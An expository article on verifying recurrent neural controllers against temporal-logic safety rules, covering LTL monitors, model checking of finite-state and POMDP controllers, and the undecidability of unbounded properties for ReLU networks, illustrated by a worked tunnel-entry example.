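# Verifying recurrent neural controllers against temporal-logic safety properties

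## Controllers that remember in a hidden vector, and what verifying one means

A recurrent neural controller is a neural network with memory that steers a machine or software agent. At each step, it receives an observation, updates its memory (a vector of real numbers called the hidden state), and picks an action. Verifying the controller means showing that it obeys a stated rule while it runs in its environment. The rule might be that a drone never leaves its corridor, or that a vehicle stays out of a tunnel until someone has declared the tunnel clear. Such rules are usually formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time.

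Model checking, the classical technique, exhaustively searches a system's states. It suits a controller whose memory is an automaton with a finite list of named states, but a hidden state is an unlabeled vector that can, in principle, take infinitely many values. Researchers have tried four main approaches to this problem: checking a fixed number of steps, finding a set of states that the system can never leave, extracting a finite-state machine from the network, and estimating the risk from sampled runs. These approaches give quite different guarantees, which is easy to miss because researchers use the same terms for all four.

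### Why a controller needs memory

Sometimes a controller needs memory because its sensors reveal only part of the environment's state. For example, a warning light may flash once and go out while the danger remains, and nothing in the current observation indicates it. The standard probabilistic model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Memory can also be necessary when the sensors are perfect, because the rule itself refers to the past. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Mehdipour and Belta, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must visit region A and then region B. The robot's exact position isn't enough to determine whether it should head for B, because that also depends on whether it has already visited A.

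Designers can translate many temporal rules into an automaton whose current state records the progress so far ("A not yet visited", "A visited"), then feed that state to the controller. Liu and colleagues worked in signal temporal logic, which is related to the logic described below but has no such automaton, so they trained a recurrent network to carry the history in its hidden state. That history is harder to interpret because the network learns what to keep, and no entry of the vector is labelled "A visited".

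### The closed loop

Controller and environment running together, each reacting to the other, form a closed loop. Write x for the environment's state, o for the observation, h for the hidden state and a for the action. One step of the loop then consists of four lines:

- oₜ = obs(xₜ): the sensors pass on some part of the environment's state.
- hₜ = upd(hₜ₋₁, oₜ): the network updates its hidden state.
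- aₜ = act(hₜ): the network picks an action.
- xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ): the environment moves to one of the states in the set τ(xₜ, aₜ).

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses the same set-up, up to notation, except that it combines the second and third lines into one function and allows several agents. The fourth line has "∈" rather than "=" because τ returns a set of possible next states, which allows for gusts of wind, other drivers and anything else the model doesn't specify. The state of the whole system is the pair (x, h), so two moments with the same x but different h can have different futures.

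Most tools for verifying neural networks check one decision at a time rather than the whole control loop, testing whether any input in some region leads to an unsafe action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a controller can pass this test at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors compound over a long run. Verifying a recurrent controller also requires choosing which hidden vectors to test. The relevant ones are the feasible hidden states, those that some real history of interaction can produce. Testing every vector in a convenient box raises alarms about hidden states the controller could never reach.

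A proof about the loop holds for a particular τ, and τ is a model. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use recurrent networks for both the controller and the environment, with the environment network approximating the physical dynamics. Their results hold for the two networks joined together. How far they carry over to the physical system depends on how good the approximation is.

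### Three kinds of recurrent unit

The function upd comes in several designs. The plain recurrent unit computes

hₜ = φ(V oₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b),

where V and R are learned matrices, b is a learned vector and φ is a simple nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise). Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe what is wrong with it: the unit overwrites its content at every step, so old information survives only if the weights keep rewriting it.

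The long short-term memory unit (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) keep a share of the old content and add new content on top. A forget gate f sets the share. It is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the unit recomputes at each step. With ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication and a tilde for the newly proposed content, the central lines are:

- LSTM: mₜ = fₜ ∘ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ m̃ₜ, and then hₜ = qₜ ∘ tanh(mₜ).
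- GRU: hₜ = fₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ∘ h̃ₜ.

De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, find four differences between the LSTM and the GRU. The LSTM has a separate gate i for new content, while the GRU weights new content by one minus the forget gate's value. Only the GRU scales down the old hidden state before computing the new proposal. The last two differences are that the LSTM passes its memory m through tanh and then scales the result by an output gate q. An LSTM therefore carries two vectors from step to step, and a verifier has to count both as hidden state.

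Designers have good reason to use gates. On one of the raw speech datasets that Chung and colleagues tried, the test error (average negative log-probability, lower is better) was 6.44 for plain tanh units, 3.59 for GRUs and 2.70 for LSTMs, though neither gated design was best on every dataset. But gates also make a network harder to verify because of the many products they introduce.

### The tunnel example

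A controller small enough to work through by hand will serve for comparing the methods. Its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0. At each step the input is a warning (w = 1), an all-clear (c = 1) or nothing (w = c = 0). The controller first updates h; it then enters the tunnel if h is below 0.5, and waits otherwise. The rule is that after a warning it must not enter until an all-clear. There are two versions of the update:

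- Version A: hₜ = max(wₜ, ReLU(hₜ₋₁ − cₜ)).
- Version B: hₜ = max(wₜ, ReLU(0.9hₜ₋₁ − cₜ)).

In both versions, a warning sets h to 1 and an all-clear sets it to 0. When there is no signal, version A leaves h unchanged, while version B multiplies it by 0.9, like a gated unit whose forget gate is stuck at 0.9, so the stored value slowly decays. Since max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a), both updates are small ReLU networks.

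| Step | Signal | h in version A | h in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warning | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | nothing | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | nothing | 1 | 0.729 |
| 5 | all-clear | 0 | 0 |

On this run, both versions wait for four steps and enter at the fifth. However, the environment may send its signals in any order and with any gaps between them.

### Rules about whole runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, expresses properties of whole runs. A run is an infinite sequence of steps, and at each step every basic statement is either true or false. Hosseini and colleagues use linear inequalities as their basic statements, and "enter" is one of these, since it means h < 0.5. Three formulas show how the logic works.

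The formula **G (warn → ¬enter)** means that whenever a warning is showing, the controller does not enter at that step. G means "always", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A controller without memory can satisfy this property by looking at the current signal.

**F enter.** F means "eventually". At some step, now or later, the controller enters.

The tunnel rule is **G (warn → (¬enter W clear))**. W stands for "weak until", so after a warning the controller must stay out until an all-clear comes, or forever if none comes. A controller without memory could obey this rule by entering only at steps that show an all-clear. Memory lets a controller also enter at a step with no signal, provided no warning is outstanding. If the memory is faulty, the controller may enter at such a step while a warning is still outstanding.

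The ordinary "until" of LTL would be the wrong operator here because it also requires the all-clear to arrive eventually, which the controller cannot bring about. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) split "until" into a safety property, which prohibits something, and a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

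A property is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing afterwards can repair it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, express this using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run such that every infinite continuation breaks the rule, and a property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. For the tunnel rule, "warning and wait, then no signal and enter" is a bad prefix. "F enter" has none, because however long the controller has waited, it could still enter at the next step. Bad prefixes are useful in practice because a finite automaton, called a monitor, can read the run and move to a bad state exactly when the rule has been broken. Verification then means checking whether the product of the environment, the controller's memory and the monitor can ever reach that bad state.

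Safety is a weak requirement, though, since a controller can satisfy the tunnel rule by never entering the tunnel. If the environment may send a warning at the first step and nothing afterwards, no controller can satisfy both the tunnel rule and "F enter".

All three formulas make unbounded claims, about every step of an endless run or about some step with no deadline. A bounded claim covers steps only up to a fixed horizon. An example is "the controller does not break the tunnel rule in its first 20 steps". Hosseini and colleagues write such claims using only the "next step" operator, repeated as often as necessary. For a safety property, a violation within 20 steps refutes the unbounded claim, but 20 steps without a violation do not prove it, because one could still occur at step 21. For the piecewise-linear systems that Hosseini and colleagues study, the bounded question is decidable,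 but the unbounded one, in general, is not.

### Sound, complete, over-approximate

A verification method is sound if its verdict "safe" is always right. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict on the problems it accepts, rather than sometimes returning "unknown". Usage varies, so a claim of completeness is worth checking against the definition behind it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) links soundness to finding proofs and completeness to finding counterexamples. Hosseini and colleagues call one of their search procedures complete because its verdict "false" is never wrong, although the procedure may return "unknown".

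Methods that are sound but incomplete are usually so because they over-approximate the set of states a system can reach. Computing that set exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method computes a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If no state in this larger set breaks the rule, the system is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach that state.

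A small network from Hosseini and colleagues shows how far computed bounds can be from the true values. At every step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and then z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + the previous z), with z starting at 0. The property to verify is that z never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. It must therefore allow for y₁ = 1 together with y₂ = 0, so its upper bound on z rises to 1, then 2, then 3. The method proves the property for two steps and fails at the third. In fact y₁ never exceeds y₂, so z is always 0. The bound gets looser with time because each step adds its own error to the error already in the bound on the previous z. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction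 Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) identifies this accumulation over time as the main obstacle in verifying recurrent networks.

How much over-approximation can be avoided depends on the recurrent unit. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and a method can treat each piece exactly by splitting the analysis into cases, which takes more computation. Zhang and Xu compute exact reachable sets for ReLU networks in this way, and relax some of the units when the computation becomes too expensive. Tanh and the sigmoid (the S-shaped function inside the gates) are curved. Lin and Hong split these too, which gives tighter bounds but not exact ones. LSTMs also multiply a sigmoid by a tanh or by a stored value, and *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) identifies these products as the key difficulty.

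### Every run, or a probability

Hosseini and colleagues count a system as satisfying a formula only if every run from every initial state satisfies it, including every initial hidden state. Their environment is non-deterministic, and τ lists what may happen without assigning probabilities. A single possible sequence of signals, however unlikely, that leads version A or B into the tunnel too early would therefore refute the rule.

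A stochastic environment, such as a POMDP, assigns a probability to each next state, so the natural answer is the probability that the controller satisfies the property. Suppose that after a warning, the all-clear comes with probability 1/2 at each step. The probability of ten steps without an all-clear is then 1/1024. A proof over all runs must cover this case as well as the common ones, but it barely affects a probability estimate. The time horizon also matters, because if warnings keep coming forever, a wait that long will eventually occur with probability 1.

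If a property is proved over all runs, the probability of violating it is zero in any stochastic environment whose possible moves all lie within τ. With finitely many signals, every bad prefix that can occur has positive probability, so a safety property that holds with probability 1 also holds on every possible run. The same is not true of "eventually" properties. In the example, the all-clear comes with probability 1, but a run without one is possible. A probability of 0.999 is a weaker guarantee than either a proof over all runs or a probability of 1, and its accuracy depends on whether the assumed probability of 1/2 was right.

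## Model checking when the memory is an explicit automaton

If the controller's memory is a finite list of named states and the environment also has finitely many states, a computer can decide whether a safety property holds at all times by checking every reachable state of the closed loop. The first step is to build the monitor.

### From the formula to its monitor

After any finite beginning of a run, the monitor has to record what the formula still demands. One way to build it is to split the formula into a demand on the current step and a demand on the rest of the run. Two identities do the splitting, with X for "at the next step":

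- G p is the same as p ∧ X G p.
- p W q is the same as q ∨ (p ∧ X (p W q)).

Let φ denote the tunnel rule, G (warn → (¬enter W clear)). At the start, the outstanding demand is φ. A step without a warning leaves φ unchanged. If a warning comes and the controller waits, the demand becomes φ ∧ (¬enter W clear). If a warning comes and the controller enters, the demand becomes "false", which no continuation can satisfy. Applying the identities to φ ∧ (¬enter W clear) produces only φ, "false" or the same formula again. The monitor therefore needs three states: idle for φ, alert for φ ∧ (¬enter W clear), and bad for "false".

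| Monitor state | Signal and action | Next monitor state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | warning, controller waits | alert |
| idle | warning, controller enters | bad |
| idle | nothing or all-clear, either action | idle |
| alert | all-clear, either action | idle |
| alert | warning or nothing, controller waits | alert |
| alert | warning or nothing, controller enters | bad |
| bad | anything | bad |

*LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017) uses a function of this kind, and observes that most automata for safety formulas have a single rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) instead rewrites the formula in first-order logic and passes it to the tool MONA, which returns the smallest deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes.

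Some safety properties have no finite monitor. *Verifying Regular Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives the example of a drinks machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. A monitor for that rule would have to count without limit. This problem doesn't arise for LTL, because Kupferman and Vardi show how to construct a finite automaton for every LTL safety formula.

### The product

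A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes, an initial node and two functions. In the notation of *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), γ(n, z) is the action the controller takes in node n on observation z, and δ(n, z) is the node it moves to. These functions correspond respectively to act and upd in a recurrent controller, with the node n in place of h.

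A state of the product is a triple (x, n, q): the environment's state, the controller's node and the monitor's state. Writing μ for the monitor's table, one step goes as follows:

- z = obs(x): the controller receives its observation.
- a = γ(n, z) and n′ = δ(n, z): it acts and updates its memory.
- q′ = μ(q, x, a): the monitor reads the events of this step, such as "warn" and "enter".
- x′ ∈ τ(x, a): the environment moves.

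The system satisfies the safety property exactly when no path through the product leads to a bad monitor state.

A search can check this directly. It starts with the initial triples, repeatedly adds every triple reachable in one step from those already found, and stops when it finds a bad triple or no new ones. It must stop because there are finitely many triples. Kupferman and Vardi stress how much simpler this is than model checking for arbitrary LTL formulas, where a violation may be an infinite run and the search has to look for cycles.

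### Version A as a two-node controller

Version A of the tunnel controller stores a real number, but its update produces only 0 or 1, so it is equivalent to a finite-state controller with two nodes. We model the environment with three states, one for each signal, and allow any signal to follow any other. The product then has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 triples. The search starts at node 0 with the monitor in idle.

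| Node, monitor | Signal | Action | Next node, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, idle | warning | wait | 1, alert |
| 0, idle | nothing | enter | 0, idle |
| 0, idle | all-clear | enter | 0, idle |
| 1, alert | warning | wait | 1, alert |
| 1, alert | nothing | wait | 1, alert |
| 1, alert | all-clear | enter | 0, idle |

Every row leads back to one of the same two pairs, so the search is complete. The two pairs combined with the three signals give six of the 18 triples, and none of the six is bad. Version A therefore obeys the tunnel rule at every step, whatever the order of the signals and however long the gaps between them.

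For comparison, consider a single-node controller that waits while a warning is showing and enters otherwise. A warning puts the monitor in the alert state while the controller waits. If there is no signal at the next step, the controller enters and the monitor moves to the bad state. The search reports this two-step run, which a designer can replay.

### From a POMDP to a Markov chain

In a POMDP, the environment moves from x to x′ with a probability P(x, a, x′) that depends on the action a. The probability of violation therefore depends on the controller that chooses the actions. Fixing a finite-state controller yields a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Chakraborty and colleagues define this chain on pairs (x, n), where the probability of moving from (x, n) to (x′, n′) is P(x, γ(n, obs(x)), x′) if n′ = δ(n,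 obs(x)), and 0 otherwise.

Partial observability causes no further difficulty here. The controller cannot observe x, but the verifier has the model and can track x explicitly.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu) gives a small example in which the controller's memory affects whether it meets the specification. Three of the environment's five states look identical, and the controller must reach a goal state with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always chooses "up" reaches the goal with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller that alternates between "up" and "down" meets the requirement.

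Adding the monitor turns each pair into a triple. Parker (2011) explains in *Automata-based properties* that a deterministic monitor leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each path of the chain corresponds to exactly one path of the product. A nondeterministic monitor would introduce choices without probabilities. With a deterministic monitor, the probability of breaking the rule equals the probability that the product ever reaches a bad state.

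That probability comes from a system of linear equations, which Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, derives. Let v(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from product state s. Then:

- v(s) = 1 if s is bad.
- v(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state.
- Otherwise v(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) v(t), where the sum runs over the possible next states t.

The system has exactly one solution. Without the second line, a harmless state that loops to itself forever would contribute only the equation v = v, which any number satisfies.

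Parker gives the example of a system that keeps attempting a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise has to be repeated. The system stops after a success and starts again after a failure. The rule allows at most two failures, so the monitor counts failures from zero to three, and reaching three breaks the rule. Let p be the probability that a round, in which the system repeats the attempt until it succeeds or fails, ends in failure. Since a repeat puts the system back where it was, p = 0.01 + 0.01p, which gives p = 1/99. Breaking the rule takes three failed rounds in a row, which has probability (1/99)³, or about one in 970,000. The equation covers any number of repeats without a cut-off.

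If the question has a deadline, the calculation is even simpler. Katoen makes the bad states absorbing, so that the chain can't leave them, and multiplies by the transition matrix once for each step. Version A needs neither calculation, because no path leads to a bad state, so the probability of violation is 0.

### What the result guarantees

The other approaches to recurrent controllers each give up at least one of the following.

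- **The object.** The result is about the controller itself, joined to the model of the environment. No simplified copy of the controller stands in for it.
- **The duration.** It covers every step of an endless run.
- **The runs.** It covers every possible run or, for a POMDP, gives the exact probability of violation. "Exact" needs a small qualification. Elimination can solve the equations exactly, but tools often use numerical methods, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the computed probabilities as correct up to a precision guarantee. (Storm is a widely used probabilistic model checker.) This numerical error is different from sampling error, because the calculation still takes in the whole chain.
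- **Failure.** If the property fails on some run, the search returns a finite run that breaks it. If the requirement is a probability threshold, one run may not be enough evidence, and the counterexample is then a finite set of violating runs whose total probability is too high.
- **The verdict.** The method always finishes and never answers "unknown". It is both sound and complete.

### What it costs

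The number of triples is at most the number of environment states times the number of nodes times the number of monitor states. With 10,000 environment states, 10 nodes and 3 monitor states, there are at most 300,000 triples. The search takes time proportional to the size of the system (states and transitions) multiplied by the size of the monitor. Solving the linear equations takes longer. Elimination takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of states, though iterative methods are also available.

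The environment is usually the biggest factor, since each added variable multiplies its number of states. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. The product construction only multiplies the sizes of its parts, and the exponential comes from translating the formula, since a short formula can require an enormous monitor. Kupferman and Vardi prove this with a rule about a stream of n-bit blocks. Slightly simplified, the rule requires the block after a marker to be one that has not appeared before. Once all 2ⁿ blocks have appeared, a marker makes a violation inevitable,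 even before the next block arrives. A monitor that recognises every bad prefix must therefore keep track of which blocks have appeared. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of blocks, which is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5, while the length of the formula grows only with the square of n.

A monitor can be much smaller if it is allowed to detect violations late. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "fine" if it catches every violating run eventually, though perhaps not at the first possible moment. In the block example, a fine automaton can guess which earlier block will recur, remember only that block and compare it with the one after the marker. In *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Lampert proved that every safety formula has a fine automaton whose size is exponential, rather than doubly exponential, in the length of the formula. Late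 detection doesn't affect the result of a check that covers all time, but a check that stops at a fixed step could miss a violation.

A nondeterministic monitor works in a search over all runs, because the search follows every possible guess. Computing probabilities requires a deterministic monitor, and determinizing can bring back the second exponential blowup. This isn't a concern for the tunnel rule, whose monitor has three states. Kupferman and Vardi also found that for natural safety formulas, a fine automaton is as easy to build as the automaton used in general LTL model checking.

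### What it takes on trust

Like any proof about the closed loop, this one depends on the model of the environment. Proving that a property holds on every run requires only that the model include every possible transition, while computing an exact probability also requires the correct transition probabilities. Volk and colleagues show how Storm handles models that give each transition probability as an interval, which helps when the modeller knows only a range.

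The modeller also decides what counts as a state. In the software that Volk and colleagues use to build models, the user defines when two states are equal, and the software explores equal states only once. If the definition leaves out something relevant, such as the controller's node, the software merges situations that have different futures. The user must also keep the number of states finite, since an unbounded counter could keep the software running forever.

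Finally, the labels must be correct. The monitor reads events such as "warn" and "enter", and someone must decide which of the model's states and actions carry those names. If "enter" marks the vehicle passing a barrier 20 metres inside the tunnel, the proof applies to passing the barrier rather than entering the tunnel. The model checker cannot detect this error.

### Finding a controller is harder than checking one

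Checking a given finite-state controller against a safety threshold takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. However, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some controller keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold. Fixing the number of nodes makes the problem decidable, and *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) reports that it is NP-complete for deterministic controllers. If a controller of fixed size may randomise, the problem is equivalent to choosing unknown probabilities in a Markov chain, as *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) showed. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that no algorithm can determine the minimum number of nodes needed in general.

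Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless prove that if some policy, however much it remembers, keeps the probability of staying safe above a threshold α, then some finite-state controller does too. The proof uses beliefs, which are probability distributions over the environment's states given the history so far. From certain beliefs, a finite-memory policy can stay safe forever with probability 1. Runs that stay safe without ever reaching one of these beliefs have total probability zero. The original policy must therefore reach one with probability above α, and for some finite d, the probability of reaching one within d steps is also above α. The new controller copies the original for up to d steps and switches to the permanently safe policy as soon as it reaches one of these beliefs.

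Therefore, if a recurrent controller meets a safety threshold in a finite POMDP, some finite-state controller meets it too. That finite-state controller may be impractically large, though, because it may have to store every history of up to d steps.

The same paper introduces CPLUS, an algorithm that searches for controllers of manageable size. It queries a sampling-based planner for good actions after particular histories, generalises the answers into a finite-state controller and checks that controller with Storm. If the check fails, CPLUS searches the counterexample for a history where the controller and the planner disagree, and uses that history to refine the controller.

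In the paper's worked example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the target is to stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first candidate controller keeps moving right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, far above the 0.3 limit on failure. The second candidate has four nodes. It moves right three times and then up and down between two safe cells, and it stays safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

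The planner's answers have no guarantee, but they don't need one because the model checker verifies the finished controller. CPLUS can still run forever or fail to find a controller. It is certain to succeed only if the planner's own policy has finite memory and meets the target with some margin.

### Two memories, only one of them infinite

The product contains two easily confused records of the past. The monitor's state records how far the run has gone towards violating the property, and it has no influence on the controller. The controller's node is the memory that the controller uses to choose its actions. In the one-node tunnel controller above, the monitor's state recorded the warning, but the controller could not use that record and entered the tunnel.

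The two memories need not be the same size either. The grid robot's controller has four nodes because it must count its moves, while a monitor for its rule needs only two states, "safe so far" and "bad". In Parker's system, the monitor has the larger memory because only the monitor counts, while the system starts afresh after each failure. A designer can give the controller the monitor's memory by feeding it the monitor's state as an extra input, provided the controller can observe the events that the monitor reads.

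The monitor only reads events, so it can be attached to any controller, including a recurrent one. The product state is then (x, h, q), where the hidden state h replaces the node. If the environment is finite, x and q still take finitely many values, and only h can take infinitely many.

The difficulty comes from the recurrent memory, not from the neural network itself. COOL-MC, a tool described in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches and adds only the states that action can lead to. If the environment is finite and the network has no memory, this produces a finite chain however complicated the network is, because the model checker needs only one action per state. A recurrent network can choose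 different actions in the same state, depending on its hidden state h.

With a fixed initial hidden state and k possible observations, a recurrent controller can have at most kᵗ different hidden states after t steps. Over all time, the number of hidden states can be infinite, but it is always countable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) states more generally that a controller with countably infinitely many nodes can represent any policy. Because the hidden states are countable, the probability of violation remains well defined, but the linear system may have infinitely many unknowns.

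In version B of the tunnel controller, if no signal comes after a warning, h keeps shrinking and never repeats a value. The monitor and the environment still have three states and three signals, respectively, but the search is no longer guaranteed to run out of new triples. Extraction restores that guarantee by replacing the hidden vectors with a finite list, while an inductive invariant keeps the vectors and describes infinitely many of them at once.

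## What can be decided when the memory is a vector of real numbers

With a real-valued hidden state, the search through the product may never end. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every unbounded property of piecewise-linear systems, in which linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" describe the controller, the environment and the initial states. ReLU networks belong to this class. Bounded properties of these systems are decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time.

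### Why a fixed number of steps is decidable

A bounded formula uses only "and", "or", "not" and "next", so it is equivalent to a combination of statements of the form "after i steps, c·x ≤ d". The verifier introduces separate variables for the environment's state and the hidden state at every step. If one step needs m variables, a horizon of t steps needs at most (t + 1)m.

Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, one for each of its straight pieces. The verifier checks whether any values satisfy all these constraints and violate the property. Fixing a case for every ReLU leaves only linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. Over t steps with k ReLUs each, there are at most 2^(kt) ways to choose the cases, so the search is finite but can be very large.

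One lemma in the published proof needs repair. Hosseini and colleagues infer that "φ or ψ" is decidable whenever φ and ψ are decidable separately. This does not follow, because "φ or ψ" can hold on every run even when neither formula does, if some runs satisfy only φ and the rest only ψ. Searching for a single run that violates the whole formula, as above, avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

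The theorem doesn't directly cover LSTMs and GRUs, whose gates use curved activation functions. Hosseini and colleagues point out that straight line segments can approximate a curve as closely as desired. A result about the approximation applies to the original network only if the analysis accounts for the approximation error.

### A Turing machine inside the hidden state

The proof for unbounded properties uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will halt. If a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, an algorithm that could always predict the network's behaviour would also solve this halting problem.

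A hidden state has a fixed number of entries, but each entry is a real number and can have any number of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 how to use those digits as a tape. Take a string of bits and write it as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for bit 0 and the digit 3 for bit 1. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Let σ be the function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises anything lower to 0 and cuts anything higher to 1. The network can then work on the string with simple arithmetic:

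- To read the leading bit, compute σ(4q − 2). Here 4q − 2 = 1.4375, so the result is 1.
- To remove a leading 1, compute 4q − 3. This gives 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for 0, 1.
- To put a new bit in front, divide q by 4 and add 1/4 or 3/4.

Two real numbers can hold a Turing machine's whole tape, one for each side of the reading head. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) note in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that one architecture with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, using one network step per machine step.

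Chen and colleagues also restate part of the 1995 result, that for every Turing machine there is a recurrent network with a designated unit that acts as a halting flag. The flag is 1 only at step T if the machine halts after T steps, and it is always 0 if the machine never halts. The original network uses σ. Because σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), they replace each unit with two ReLU units and read the flag as the difference between them.

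Hosseini and colleagues put a network of this kind in a closed loop with a very simple environment. The controller sees the environment's state exactly, and the environment's next state is the controller's last output. The environment has to copy the output because the formulas in their logic refer to the environment's state, not the network's hidden state. The first output, a₁, is the halting flag, so the property "eventually a₁ > 1/2" holds exactly when the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide this property for every network.

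For this last step, Hosseini and colleagues cite a different theorem of Chen and colleagues (their Theorem 8), by which no algorithm can decide whether a network assigns some string a probability above a given threshold. That theorem is an awkward fit because its networks compute probabilities with exponentials and so aren't piecewise-linear. The halting flag gives the same conclusion using only ReLU networks.

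The undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every controller, but some controllers are still easy to verify. A six-row table was enough for version A of the tunnel controller.

### Controllers without memory

Akintunde and colleagues had published a similar theorem in 2022 for controllers with no memory. Hosseini and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored that paper, report in a footnote that its proof contains an error. The proof builds a step function, which jumps from one value to another, out of ReLUs. This is impossible because ReLUs are continuous, and adding, multiplying and composing continuous functions finitely many times always gives a continuous function.

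The same conclusion can be proved another way. In the loop just described, a memoryless ReLU network can compute one step of the Turing machine simulation from the state it observes. The environment returns the result to the network, so the environment stores the tape. A continuous function can read the leading bit of q, because q is at most 1/2 when that bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1, which lets the function rise from 0 to 1 in between.

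The undecidability therefore comes from unlimited precision somewhere in the control loop. If the environment is finite, only the hidden state can have that precision.

### From "eventually" to "always"

The proof concerns an "eventually" property, whereas a safety property requires that something never happens. In general, disproving an "eventually" property doesn't prove the corresponding safety property. If some runs reach a₁ > 1/2 and others don't, then neither "eventually a₁ > 1/2" nor "always a₁ ≤ 1/2" holds for every run.

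The simulating system, however, is deterministic and can start from a single initial state and hidden state, so it has only one run. On that run, "always a₁ ≤ 1/2" is true exactly when "eventually a₁ > 1/2" is false. An algorithm that decided "always" for every system could therefore decide "eventually" for these systems by reversing its answer, which would again solve the halting problem. Unbounded safety is thus undecidable too.

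### Violations are easier to establish than safety

If a piecewise-linear system violates a safety property, a verifier that checks horizon 1, then 2, then 3, and so on will eventually find the violation, because it occurs after finitely many steps and each bounded check is decidable. Since the general problem is undecidable, no algorithm can also confirm safety for every system that is safe.

No sound method can prove safety for every safe system, however much time it has. If one could, running it alongside the search for violations would settle every case, because one of the two would always finish. That would contradict the theorem. A different method may succeed on the systems the first one misses, but it will miss others.

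A verifier also cannot compute, from the size of the system, a horizon beyond which no new violation can appear. If it could, checking up to that horizon would decide the unbounded question. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for language models: the length of the most probable string can exceed every computable bound. Even a small machine can run for a long time before halting. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps. If a network simulated that machine, the property "the flag never becomes 1" would pass every bounded check that ended before the machine halted, and then fail.

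### Real computers have finite precision

No physical controller stores infinitely many digits. If each number has a fixed number of bits, the hidden state can take only finitely many values. If the environment is also finite, the product of controller and environment is finite, and the model checking described in the previous section decides the property.

The reply is correct, and it helps when the memory is small. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the decaying h in version B of the tunnel controller stops changing in fewer than a thousand steps, because 0.9h eventually rounds to zero or to the number already stored. An exhaustive search would therefore finish quickly.

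The number of possible hidden states grows exponentially with the number of bits used to store them. A hidden state of 32 units with 32 bits each has 2^1024 possible values, or about 10^308. Many may be infeasible, but the verifier has no list of them in advance.

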